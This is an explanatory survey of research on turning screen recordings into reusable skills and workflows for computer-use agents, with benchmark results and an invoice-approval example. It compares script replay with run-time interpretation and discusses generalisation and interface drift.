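ShowUI-Aloha, which researchers at the National University of Singapore presented in January 2026, writes its workflow one action at a time. It first cleans up the input log. For each action, a model then receives the marked images, notes on that type of action and a summary of up to three earlier steps. The model writes a description of the action, and software removes any screen coordinates from it. A saved step reads, for example, "Click the search bar in the taskbar."

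At run time, a planner reads the new task, the current screen and the saved steps, and proposes the next action. A separate component performs that one click or typed entry. The planner then checks the screen and changes the plan if the action didn't have the intended result. It uses the saved steps as a reference, so it can skip some of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, with GPT-4o as the model. A person first demonstrated a variant of each task. In one case, the person showed the agent how to copy a single picture, and the agent then had to copy every file with a certain extension into a new folder while keeping the folder structure. The agent got one attempt of up to 50 steps at each task, with no credit for partial success. It completed 217 tasks, or 60.1%. Its success rate was 91.3% in Chrome but 37.6% on tasks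 that involved several applications, which are closest to the clerk's work. The most common error was choosing the wrong control, particularly among similar icons in crowded toolbars.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the best agent without demonstrations scored 56.4%, but they warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the other agents could earn partial credit. In their more informative test on 30 of the tasks, the agent completed 19 (63.3%) with the demonstration and 11 (36.7%) without it. The demonstrations probably helped, but with so few tasks the size of the gain is uncertain. Without the planner's memory of its earlier steps, success fell to 50.0%.

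Tencent's UI-Mate app, from August 2026, organises a workflow into subtasks as well as single steps. Its recorder groups the raw input into actions and takes two video frames for each, one at the moment of the action to show its target and one afterwards to show its effect. For the clerk's click on Approve, the second frame would show the new status. The next stage, Demo2Workflow, uses a model to describe each action from its two frames and sort the actions into named subtasks, such as "Check the amount against the order". The clerk can correct the result, and the app stores her corrections separately from the model's text so that neither overwrites the other.

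*UI-Mate* represents a demonstration as a series of subtasks, each with three parts:

d = (s₁, …, s_N), where sₙ = (ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ)

Here ℓₙ is the subtask's goal, vₙ is a test the agent can apply to the screen to check whether the subtask is complete, and uₙ is a list of action descriptions without pixel positions. A pointer marks the current subtask. When the test succeeds, the agent reports the subtask complete and the pointer moves to the next one. The agent always sees every subtask's goal, labelled as done, current or still to do, but it sees the detailed actions for only the current one. The Tencent team found that showing the agent the entire demonstration at once could confuse it about its progress, so that it followed steps from later stages. In one example, a recording of 323 actions in Godot, a program for making games, became seven subtasks.

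The pointer is reliable only if the agent correctly judges when a step is complete. If the agent considers "Check the amount against the order" complete as soon as both documents are open, it will approve the invoice without comparing them.

Demonstrations usually helped UI-Mate. On 30 OSWorld tasks, its average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%, although four tasks scored lower. The team had chosen tasks that the agent failed without help but a stronger agent could solve, so the gain would probably be smaller on a more typical set of tasks. On ten very long tasks, most in Godot, the average rose from 76.8% to 81.2%, and three tasks scored lower.

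OmegaUse-SOP writes standard operating procedures (SOPs), the step-by-step instructions that companies give their staff for routine work. It comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu and a power engineering firm. Xiao, An and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-SOP*, describe four stages:

1. *Observe* saves a screenshot just before each click or keystroke and cuts out the image of the control the user clicked.
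2. *Reason* uses a model to turn each event into an instruction, such as "type the project name into the project-name field".
3. *Configure* lets the user choose which values are parameters and add rules that the recording doesn't show.
4. *Execute* gives the agent the information for the current step, then compares the resulting screen with the one from the demonstration. If they differ in a way that matters, the user can continue, retry or stop.

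Xiao and colleagues tested the system on five tasks in PVsyst, a program that simulates solar power plants. With only an instruction, Qwen3-VL completed one task, Opus 4.7 two and GPT-5.5 three. With the procedure, each model completed all five. When the researchers left out the Reason stage and gave Qwen3-VL the raw log, it completed only two.

These scores are hard to interpret because they count the best of three attempts. An agent that succeeded on half its attempts would pass any one task 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) and would have about an even chance of passing all five. A domain expert also added rules after watching the agent make mistakes in trials. For example, the agent sometimes kept an old value for the tilt of the solar panels instead of the one the user had just given, so the expert wrote a rule that the user's value takes priority. The scores therefore reflect a procedure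 that an expert has tuned, not the first draft that a clerk would start with.

### Grouped steps against a flat list

UI-Mate groups its steps under subtasks, while OmegaUse-SOP writes an instruction for each action. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), Xing, Lin and Lieberman of MIT tested whether grouping makes a difference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same recorded actions in different layouts for 85 Google Slides tasks.

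One task was to make a title bold and set its font size to 36 points. The flat log lists seven actions, from clicking the title to pressing Enter. The grouped version divides them into three subgoals: select the title, make it bold and set the font size. Software groups the actions by fixed rules, such as starting a new subgoal when the user moves to another part of the window. A fuller version also includes the conditions that should hold before and after each subgoal and marks the font size as a parameter.

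Each task was run three times in each layout, 1,275 runs in total, and counted as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The table shows the results for the 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional".

| What Claude received | Tasks passed, of 43 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 33 | 76.7% |
| Description and flat log | 37 | 86.0% |
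| Description and flat log, with a type label on each step | 37 | 86.0% |
| Description and grouped steps | 39 | 90.7% |
| Description and grouped steps, with conditions and parameters | 39 | 90.7% |

On the other 42 tasks, which had precise descriptions, all five versions scored between 85.7% and 88.1%. A demonstration made no clear difference when the instruction already specified what to do.

The full grouped version does statistically significantly better than no demonstration (p = 0.031), but the evidence that grouping beats a flat log is much weaker. Claude failed six vague tasks without a demonstration and passed all six with either the grouped steps or the flat log. The entire difference between flat and grouped comes from two other tasks, which were to make a title and subtitle consistent and to make a slide look professional. Claude passed both every time with no demonstration,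 failed both with the flat log and passed both with the grouped steps. Grouping therefore only prevented the harm that the flat log did in these two cases, but it is still a sensible default because it adds almost no overhead.

The conditions and parameters could help little in this test. Claude wrote its whole plan in advance and software then carried it out through the Google Slides API, so Claude could never compare a condition with the screen. The same annotations might be more useful in a system such as UI-Mate, which looks at the screen before every step.

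In two of the precise tasks, the demonstration contained coordinates or colours that didn't fit the task. Claude passed both tasks without a demonstration but failed them with every kind of demonstration, even the one with marked parameters. A clerk's skill that still contains November's order number could fail in a similar way, even if the model has organised the steps well.

### The case for fixed replay

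If a task is the same every month, there is a strong argument for leaving the model out once the workflow exists, as AppAgent-Claw does. After the user records a task, a person or an agent reviews the step descriptions, and the software then repeats the sequence. It looks for each control using a small image saved during the recording, and after each action it checks that the expected effect has appeared on the screen. An auditor can read the workflow in advance and know what it will do.

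AppAgent-Claw gets this predictability from strict limits. The reviewer can't add, remove or reorder actions, so if one is wrong, the user has to record the task again. Song and colleagues also advise varying only text that doesn't affect later steps, such as the body of a message. A search term should stay fixed because it affects what appears next. That would rule out much of the clerk's work, since she searches for a different order number each time.

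In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared a script with an agent on a real task, retrieving patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal for a doctor in Brazil. They wrote the script with Playwright, a browser automation tool, and built the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

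| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on which reports to download | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

If an invoice took as long as a patient, the script would finish forty in about eleven minutes, while the agent would take well over two hours. The agent would cost only about six dollars more, so the clerk would care more about speed and errors.

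The portal's interface was stable, which suits a script. The researchers wrote their script by hand instead of deriving it from a recording, and the agent ran on an inexpensive model from an earlier generation. A stronger model might have matched the script's accuracy, but it would still have added a delay at every step. In a run that the UI-Mate team timed, the median step took about three seconds, two of them spent running the model.

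Giving an agent a ready-made plan reduces this cost only slightly. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes a system that compiles recordings of screen activity into plans for replay. In a live comparison, an agent with such a plan saved about 14% compared with an agent that worked from the accessibility tree. The study's much larger savings are estimates for replay without a model.

### The case for interpretation at run time

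Predictable actions can still be wrong, like the stored click that approves Cato's invoice in December. A script with the right rule could avoid this mistake, but somebody would have to foresee every variation, including the supplier that prints the order number in the footer. An agent can read an invoice layout that wasn't in the recording, and can stop and ask when something looks odd. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so the clerk can correct them herself.

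UI-Mate is designed to give the live screen priority over the demonstration. Some of its training demonstrations matched the task only in part or not at all, so that the model would learn not to follow them blindly. Most of the training demonstrations also left out routine actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, which the model had to supply itself.

This flexibility seems to help on long office tasks. UI-Mate averaged 216 steps with a demonstration and 173 without one, because without one it often stopped before finishing the repeated parts of a task. A fixed recording of one invoice being processed could not continue through forty invoices unless somebody added a loop.

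The disadvantage is that two runs of the same workflow can differ. On one of UI-Mate's long tasks, five runs with the same demonstration scored from 37% to 77%.

### Hybrids

The two arguments apply to different parts of the clerk's work. Searching for an order number and adding a line to a spreadsheet hardly change from month to month, so a script can do them. Reading an invoice from a new supplier requires interpretation, so a model could extract the figures. Ordinary code could then compare the two amounts, which takes no interpretation, and allow the approval only if they agree.

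*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes moving work from agents to fixed workflows once the agents' runs have succeeded. Software extracts the workflow from records of those runs. A run directed by agents uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the fragments of text that providers usually charge for. A hybrid workflow that calls a model only to interpret or classify something uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a fixed workflow uses none.

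A workflow can also come from a single run. The system in *Good to Go* (2026) records the tool calls an agent makes when it first performs a recurring task. It turns the changeable values into variables and replays the calls without a model when the task recurs, with a fallback for replays that fail.

When a script falls back on a model, the model's role needs limits. If the script can't find the Approve button, the model could look for it elsewhere in the window and then return control to the script. If the model took over the whole invoice, it would also decide whether to pay, just when something unusual had happened. It is safer to let the model find the button but keep the comparison of amounts in code.

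### The route or the goal

A demonstration shows one way to reach a result, and designers disagree about how closely an agent should follow it. OmegaUse-SOP keeps to the demonstrated method, with a Reason stage that explains the recorded actions without planning different ones. *Work2Skill* similarly prompts its skill-writing model to have the agent use the application's visible controls.

Microsoft's Skill Recorder turns a screen recording into a skill for Microsoft's agents, prioritising the user's goal. According to the documentation reproduced in CodeKK's *skill-recorder*, it reconstructs the user's overall intent and a list of steps, and it prefers the agent's own tools to repeating clicks. The result can be a skill that runs on demand or, as Cloud Wars reports, an automation that starts on a schedule or when triggered. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which is about agents that explore specialised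 software, tells the agent to prefer code when using the interface would be fragile, slow or ambiguous.

A method that works for a person may not work for an agent. The Rundown AI's *Automate Tasks With Claude’s “Record a Skill” Feature* describes testers recording themselves uploading a large video to YouTube through Safari. Claude identified YouTube's API as more reliable in the long run, but the testers chose to stay with the browser. The upload stalled because Safari didn't support the actions Claude needed, and the Chrome alternative couldn't handle such a large file. This is one anecdote, and The Rundown AI doesn't report trying the API, which may also have had problems.

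The Google Slides study is better evidence that a demonstration can help even when the agent uses a different method from the user's. The recordings consisted of clicks and keystrokes, but Claude's plans used the API. In one task, Claude had to add contact information to a slide. Without a demonstration, it tried to write in a body text area that the slide didn't have. The demonstration showed the user creating a text box first, and Claude did the same through the API instead of the menus.

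Creating the text box was part of the route, but the result depended on it. In another example, from ShowUI-Aloha, a user edits a file, copies it into a folder that GitHub Desktop monitors, and then saves the change in that program. An agent without the demonstration skipped the copying and got stuck because GitHub Desktop had no change to save. An agent given only the goal can miss a necessary step like this, but copying every click also repeats the incidental actions in the recording.

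Some details of how the clerk does the task are probably accidental, such as the order in which she opens her windows. An agent could also safely write to the spreadsheet directly instead of typing into its cells. Replacing the click on Approve with an API call is riskier. The accounting program might warn her about a duplicate invoice before it accepts the approval, or record her as the person responsible, and the API call might do neither. The recording doesn't show whether the company relies on these controls, so the agent should ask before it changes how approvals happen.

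## Reuse with new inputs, new tasks and other models

Each month the clerk has a new folder of invoices, but the accounting program looks the same as when she made her recording. *Generalisation* here means that a learned workflow succeeds when the request changes but the software doesn't. The request can change a little or a lot, and a different model may carry it out.

| What changes | Example with the invoice skill |
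|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent processes the recorded invoice again in a test copy of the program |
| The values | The agent processes April's invoices by the same rules |
| The task | The agent uses the skill as a guide to entering a supplier's credit note |
| The executor | A cheaper or newer model follows the skill |

The clerk needs a skill that works with new values every month, but much of the published evidence comes from repeating the recorded task, which is easier.

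### The same task again

Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025) tested exact repetition in *Instruction Agent*. A person recorded each task, and GPT-4o turned every action into an instruction that names the control and the expected effect. The agent then followed the instructions strictly in order. A verifier compared the screen before and after each click. If the click failed, a backtracker tried to restore the earlier screen so the agent could try again.

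The reason for this strictness is that errors accumulate. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is one step's chance of success. At 98% per step, an agent finishes a 30-step task 55% of the time. At 99.5%, it finishes 86% of the time.

The researchers drew 20 tasks at random from the 130 OSWorld tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed. Their agent completed 12 of them (60%). It completed nine without the backtracker, and eight with neither the backtracker nor the verifier. Because the researchers chose only tasks the other agents had failed, the result shows that a demonstration can make a hard task feasible but doesn't measure the average benefit. The full agent failed the other eight tasks despite having a complete list of steps, often because it clicked in the wrong place. A separate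 model, trained to locate controls on the screen, chose the click positions, and the researchers expect these mistakes to become rarer as such models improve.

Li and colleagues suggest that a demonstration can often work for a similar task after minor edits, but they tested no variants. In one of their tasks, the agent bookmarks the web pages of several researchers, and the instructions list each person by name. Someone would have to rewrite those instructions before the agent could bookmark another team's pages.

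### How Work2Skill tested reuse

*Work2Skill* is more useful for the clerk's question, because it tests the same skills on the recorded tasks and on altered versions. Its 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total, cover tasks from two benchmarks. The 64 from MyPCBench are everyday and office tasks set in a user's own context, such as continuing a tax return the user had started. The other 286, from OSWorld-Verified, are more general desktop tasks.

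For each demonstration, a model received the task instruction and the recording, and chose which parts to inspect. It could read the action log, open stored images or sample the video, then draft a skill and return to the recording if the draft was missing something. In one example, a restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls and looked at 22 images and two passes of video frames. The model never ran its skill. A final check confirmed that the file had the right structure and that the model had read it back, but not that the instructions were correct. Similarly, when the clerk saves a skill straight after recording it, the skill has not been tested.

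Four models then carried out the tasks, each using the skills it had written itself: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers compared these runs with runs that had no skill and with runs that had text from either ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial, which turns recordings into illustrated tutorials. To keep the conditions equal, they reduced both methods to plain text, which removed Demo2Tutorial's pictures and ShowUI-Aloha's planner. The comparison therefore covers only written guidance, and either system might do better in its original form.

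The researchers also wrote a variant of each MyPCBench task, with help from GPT-5.6 and a human check. Some variants change only the values. For example, one original task was to book an evening flight to New York's JFK airport with a seat on the left, and its variant was to book a morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. Other variants are closer to a new task. In the tax program SpeedTax, the original task was to advance an unfinished return to the review step, while the variant was to look up refunds and a confirmation number in a return already filed. The models received the skill from the original task unchanged.

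### Results on recorded tasks and variants

The table shows the share of MyPCBench tasks on which the agent met every requirement.

| Executor | Recorded tasks, no skill | Recorded tasks, with skill | Variants, no skill | Variants, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
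| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

Most of the skill's value for GPT-5.5 seems to have carried over from the recorded tasks to the variants. With the skill, the model completed 31 of the 64 recorded tasks and 30 of the 64 variants. Its completion rate rose by 25 percentage points on the recorded tasks but only 9.4 on the variants, mainly because it had completed 15 recorded tasks and 24 variants without the skill. Its mean score, which gives credit for each requirement met, rose by 10.5 points on the recorded tasks and 8.3 on the variants.

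The 25-point gain may also be overstated, because the starting figure of 23.4% is low. With the text from either of the other methods, GPT-5.5 completed 37.5% of the recorded tasks. With Demo2Tutorial's text, the model's mean score rose by only half a point, so the text mostly turned near misses into complete successes. This is possibly because the researchers put all guidance inside a short standard text with an instruction to verify the result before finishing. The runs without a skill had no such text. Chance may also have contributed, since Demo2Tutorial's text gave no such benefit on the variants. The 11-point lead over the other methods is probably a better estimate than the 25-point gain of what a good skill adds for this model.

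Opus 4.8 completed five more recorded tasks and six more variants. A success rate near 50% on 64 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, and *Work2Skill* gives no confidence intervals, so each of these gains could be partly luck. The mean score rose for all four models on both sets of tasks, which is more convincing evidence of improvement.

The best result was Opus 4.8 on the variants, where 45% of runs still missed at least one requirement. Most of them got close, as the mean score was 87 out of 100. A nearly complete result is still useful for some work, but in the clerk's case, such a run could find the right invoice and order, fill in the right cost centre and then approve the payment without comparing the amounts.

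The restaurant booking shows what a good skill can add. The user asks for a table for ten, but wants three other restaurants found as fallbacks and the top two saved as favourites before the booking is confirmed with a note. With the text from either of the other methods, GPT-5.5 made the booking but didn't finish the work on the fallbacks, and scored 55 out of 100. With its skill, it scored 100. The skill includes a warning that the search form may reset the date and party size, and it puts the final confirmation after the fallbacks. It also refers throughout to restaurants in the Scranton area, because the original request did. If the next request were for Philadelphia, the executor would have to treat Scranton as a detail of the original request rather than part of the procedure.

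### What the recording contributed

*Work2Skill* also withheld parts of the recording while GPT-5.5 wrote its skills for the recorded MyPCBench tasks. Removing the stored images, the descriptions of the controls or the key logs lowered full success by 14 to 22 points, to between 27% and 34%, which is below the 37.5% achieved with the other methods' text.

Removing the stored images lowered the mean score the most, to 74.6. This was about the same as with no skill, even though the model still had the video and could take frames from it. This may mean that a model makes poor use of a long video unless something marks the important moments. Removing the key logs caused the largest fall in full success, but that version also lost the markers showing where the user had clicked, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the keystrokes.

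Skills made from only a written list of actions and control names were better than those made from only the raw video, though neither were as good as those made from the full recording. This is mildly encouraging for recorders such as Computer History, which take no pictures.

The researchers also tried telling the model in what order to inspect the evidence. Full success was 6.3 points higher when the model chose the order itself, but writing each skill took about 13% more tokens.

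In every version, the model that wrote the skill had at least part of a recording, so the experiment can't show how well it would have done from the task instruction alone. The model also had detailed guidance on writing skills, including instructions to add checks on the final result and, where necessary, to reopen a page to confirm that a change had been saved. Several of the benchmark's requirements reward such checks, so some of the improvement may come from general advice that the model could have followed without a recording.

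### Related tasks

A recording of the clerk handling an invoice might also help with a credit note, which uses many of the same screens. *LearnAct* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of transfer on Android phones. Its system searches a collection of demonstrations for the one whose instruction is most similar to the new request, then gives the agent a written description of that demonstration's steps.

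Their main test covered 251 tasks in nine apps and gave the agent demonstrations of other tasks in the same app. It measured how often the agent's next action matched the one a person had taken. One demonstration raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's match rate from 19.3% to 51.7%, and three raised it to 57.7%. UI-TARS-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, started at 77.5% and rose to 82.8% with one demonstration. A second or third demonstration brought no further gain.

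The researchers also grouped the tasks by how closely they resembled the demonstration. The table gives the gain from one demonstration in percentage points.

| Similarity to the demonstration | Gemini 1.5 Pro | UI-TARS-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar screens and similar actions | +35.6 | +6.6 |
| Similar screens, different actions | +33.2 | +6.4 |
| Different screens, similar actions | +30.5 | +5.9 |
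| Different screens, different actions | +29.3 | +2.8 |

UI-TARS kept most of the benefit when either the screens or the actions were similar, but its gain fell by more than half when neither was. Invoices and credit notes involve similar screens and similar actions, so they should be a favourable case. Gemini gained almost as much from a dissimilar demonstration as from a similar one, and even demonstrations picked at random, with their steps described, brought it to 41.6%. Gemini may therefore have learned mainly how to operate a phone or how to express its actions in the expected form, so its gains are weak evidence that it learned a particular procedure. The dissimilar demonstrations were also only relatively different, because every pair came from the same app and the researchers set a high bar for "similar".

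Matching a person's next action is much easier than finishing a whole task, and these tasks averaged about 13 steps. The researchers left Gemini out of their live test because it had completed few tasks in early trials. Across the test's 101 tasks, demonstrations raised the success rate of UI-TARS from 18.1% to 32.8% and that of another small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 9.9% to 21.1%. The researchers had recorded a demonstration for each of these tasks, so the test may be closer to repeating a task with new values than to attempting a related task. All of these models are now old, so the pattern of gains is more informative than the success rates.

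A newer study of web browsing, *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger improvements. Its system, BrowserBC, turns recordings of people using websites into short skill cards. Each card covers when the skill applies, what to do, what counts as finished and how to recover from common failures. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and followed the cards, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on WebArena-Hard, a set of 258 tasks on copies of websites that the researchers host themselves. On ClawBench, a set of 152 tasks on live websites, it rose from 32.9% to 68.4%.

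The study's appendix makes these gains look less like transfer. On WebArena-Hard, each skill came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks. On ClawBench, the agent first attempted the tasks without skills, the researchers made skills from successful demonstrations, and the agent then tried again with a skill matched to the task or its subject area. The model that wrote the ClawBench skills could also use the rubric that later determined whether a run passed. The researchers removed specific answers, but the grading criteria alone are a considerable help, and the clerk's agent would not have them unless she wrote them.

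Yang and colleagues also ran a small desktop study of 30 cases. The agent solved 11 without a skill and six more with one. It failed the other 13 either way because of problems operating the software, such as a dialogue box that blocked the window or a file picker that it couldn't use.

### A different executor

The model that runs a skill may not be the one that wrote it. A company might pay for a strong model to write the skill once, then use a cheaper one to run it every month. The maker of the clerk's assistant can also replace its model without her doing anything.

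*Work2Skill* swapped the skills of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on the 64 recorded MyPCBench tasks. The table shows full success.

| Who wrote the skill | Run by GPT-5.5 | Run by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 23.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4% | 14.1% |

Both models did better with GPT-5.5's skills, but which model executed them mattered far more. Qwen completed only one more of the 64 tasks with GPT-5.5's skills than with its own.

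Yang and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the agents that used the skills. On 30 read-only WebArena-Hard tasks, a cheaper agent with skills written by Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 77% of the time, against 80% for the larger agent with the same skills. Skills written by a weaker model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, barely helped either agent. The researchers conclude that a company can write skills once with a good model and reuse them cheaply.

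The two results are compatible if a skill mainly tells the agent where to go and when to stop. An agent that can already operate a website then needs little else to look up a figure. Many of the MyPCBench tasks require the agent to change something and check the result, and Qwen3.5-9B used about 70 of its 100 permitted steps on an average task. Approving invoices is more like these tasks than like looking up a figure. Before switching to a cheaper executor, the clerk's company should find out whether that model can use the accounting program at all, because a better skill won't help if the model can't. Neither study tested a skill on a later version of the model that wrote it, though that is the change most users will experience.

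### Skills that make results worse

Guidance can also lower performance. With ShowUI-Aloha's text, Opus 4.8 completed 34.4% of the recorded MyPCBench tasks, down from 42.2% with no guidance. Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, completed two of these tasks instead of four, although chance could explain so small a difference. On OSWorld-Verified, the same text slightly lowered full success for all four models. In the *LearnAct* test, UI-TARS matched 92.6% of a person's actions in the messaging app Signal without help, 89.3% with one demonstration and 84.4% with two or three. The form of ShowUI-Aloha's text may be part of the problem. It describes one recorded action after another, and flat lists of this kind misled Claude on a few of the Google Slides tasks.

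In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills and with none, and collected cases in which a skill led to failure although the agent succeeded without it or with a similar one. They confirmed 125 such failures. In 86 of them, the agent got wrong or left out a required part of the task, such as a field, a calculation or an output format. The skills were rarely off topic, but they usually contained an assumption that didn't fit the task.

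These counts don't measure how often skills do harm, because the researchers looked specifically for failures. As a rough guide, they cite the earlier benchmark SkillsBench, where carefully prepared skills helped on average but lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks. Most of this evidence comes from software engineering and from skills that people wrote or shared online. A recorded skill seems at least as likely to contain a hidden assumption, because every recording includes incidental details.

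A skill can also waste time without causing a failure. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used more tokens and more time than in a comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The most common cause was excessive checking, with 67 cases. The clerk would probably accept some extra checks before a payment, but not a full review of the folder after every invoice.

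Treating the skill as advice can limit the damage. In the BrowserBC experiments, an agent that always followed its skill succeeded on 77.5% of WebArena-Hard tasks, while one that could depart from the skill when the page contradicted it succeeded on 81.4%. This freedom helps when the screen shows that the skill is wrong, but not when the skill contains the wrong approval rule, because the invoice list looks the same under either rule.

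The agent also has to pick the right skill. *Work2Skill* always gave the agent the matching one, as did most of the BrowserBC tests. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit of skills shrinks as conditions become more realistic and the agent has to search a large collection. Even so, finding skills and adapting them to the task raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark with no skills of its own.

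The quality of the skills that the search returns also matters. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), agents attempted the same 417 tasks twice, once with the more useful half of a skill library and once with the less useful half. They received the same number of skills each time, but succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with the better half and 10.2% with the other. Retrieving the right skill is a concern for a department with six slightly different invoice skills, but much less so for a clerk with only one.

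### When a stronger model no longer needs showing

As models improve, a demonstration should become less necessary for tasks that anybody could work out from the screen. Results on OSWorld-Verified fit this expectation. Opus 4.8 completed 78.0% of the tasks without a skill and 79.4% with one, a difference of four tasks in 286. GPT-5.5, which completed fewer tasks without a skill, gained 22 with one. For ordinary tasks such as changing a setting or reformatting a document, the clerk could try a plain request first and record herself only if that fails.

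Having less room to improve seems to explain only part of Opus 4.8's smaller gain on OSWorld. Its skills prevented about one in 16 of its failures there, compared with one in seven on the recorded MyPCBench tasks and one in six on the variants. MyPCBench tasks depend more on a particular user's context, so demonstrations may remain useful for longer there. However, the numbers are small, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

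A skill can supply more than knowledge of the software. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, classified how skills affected agents across several benchmarks. The skill mainly steadied the agent's procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. This suggests that a more capable model could eventually provide most of the measured benefit itself.

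Local facts may matter more than MyPCBench can show. A benchmark can only show that a fact is useful if its tasks depend on that fact, and most of the MyPCBench requests quoted in *Work2Skill* state their requirements openly. For example, one task originally asked for the three largest positions in a trading account, with ties going to the higher cost. A variant asks for the two smallest, with ties going to the lower cost. Because the new request contains the whole rule, the agent can succeed by using the skill to navigate the program and ignoring the old rule.

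The clerk's request is more like "process April's invoices", which leaves out local rules such as the one about freight. If the skill has the wrong rule, the request won't correct it. None of these experiments measures success when the request omits such rules, although that is when the case for needing a demonstration is strongest.

The experiments also don't test how well skills hold up over time. Nearly all of them kept the software fixed and started each task from a prepared state. ClawBench is a partial exception, because its live websites may change between runs, but Yang and colleagues don't report separately how the skills performed where a page had changed. Nobody used one skill for months while a company's suppliers and cost centres changed.

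## When the interface or the starting state has changed

A skill the clerk recorded in March may have to work in September with a newer version of the accounting program. *Interface drift* is a change in the software's layout, wording or steps after the recording. A *changed starting state* means the software is the same, but a person or an earlier run has left it in a different condition, for example with a filter still on. A pop-up or an expired login can also interrupt a run.

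### What can go wrong with the invoices

The table compares the likely behaviour of a script that finds controls by name and an agent that follows the clerk's skill.

| What has changed | Fixed script | Interpreting agent |
|---|---|---|
| The Approve button has moved | Still finds it by name | Finds it on the screen |
| The button now reads "Release for payment" | Stops, because no control has the name "Approve" | Probably clicks it, although the new button may send the money at once |
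| The form has a new mandatory field for a tax code | Presses Approve and gets an error message, which it misses unless it checks the invoice's status | Asks for the code, or enters a plausible one |
| A pop-up covers the list | Clicks the pop-up by mistake, or stops | Usually closes it and continues |
| The login has expired | Finds no invoice list and stops | Reports the problem, tries to sign in, or keeps clicking |
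| A filter from the last session hides some invoices | Processes the visible invoices and reports success | Does the same, unless it compares the list with the folder |
| An earlier run stopped halfway | Starts again from the first invoice and adds duplicate lines to the spreadsheet | May notice the approved invoices and skip them |
| The list is empty | Repeats its loop zero times and reports success | Reports that nothing is due, or looks for invoices elsewhere |
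| Two suppliers have the name Acme | Picks the first one or stops with an error, depending on the tool | Picks the likelier one, perhaps after checking the address |

A missing or renamed button usually stops a script, so the clerk knows something is wrong. A changed starting state can be worse because every step still works. Suppose the folder contains forty invoices, but a leftover filter shows only the twelve above €1,000. The executor approves those twelve correctly and adds a line for each to the spreadsheet. A final check that every approved invoice has its own line would pass, but the other 28 invoices would go unpaid.

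Comparing the number of invoices in the folder with the number in the list would catch this. But the clerk's recording probably doesn't include that check, because no filter was on when she made it. She would have to add an instruction to the skill for the executor to clear all filters and count the invoices before it starts.

### Why one slip leads to another

A demonstration normally shows only the states on a successful path. The clerk opens the right invoice, finds the right order and approves the payment, so the recording doesn't show what to do after opening the wrong order. If the agent makes that mistake, the skill's next instruction, to compare the amounts, still seems to apply. The agent finds that the amounts differ and writes to a colleague about a discrepancy that doesn't exist.

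*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from tests on Android phones. An app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term into it. GPT-4o recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the term, although the search bar now contained only the app's own suggestions. It had acted on the record of its earlier actions, which included typing the term, instead of on the screen.

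Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such slips can cost a system trained to copy an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner makes an error with probability ε at each step while it is in states that the expert also visits. Every wrong step costs 1. After a slip, the learner may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A slip at the first step can therefore cost T, a slip at the second T − 1, and so on:

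expected extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≤ T²ε

If a learner had a 1% chance of error at each step of a 30-step task, it would get 0.3 steps wrong on average if it always returned to the correct path after a mistake, and about 4.2 if it never did. For a 60-step task, the averages would be 0.6 and about 15.2, so doubling the length would more than triple the number of wrong steps for the learner that can't recover.

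In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each state the learner reached, including the wrong ones, with the action she would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The expected extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert handles everything after it.

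In much of the clerk's work, mistakes are easy to undo. If she opens the wrong window, she can close it with one click. Approving a payment that goes out immediately is much harder to undo, and even an expert may be unable to get the money back. Corrections can teach the executor to avoid that mistake next time, but they don't make it easier to undo.

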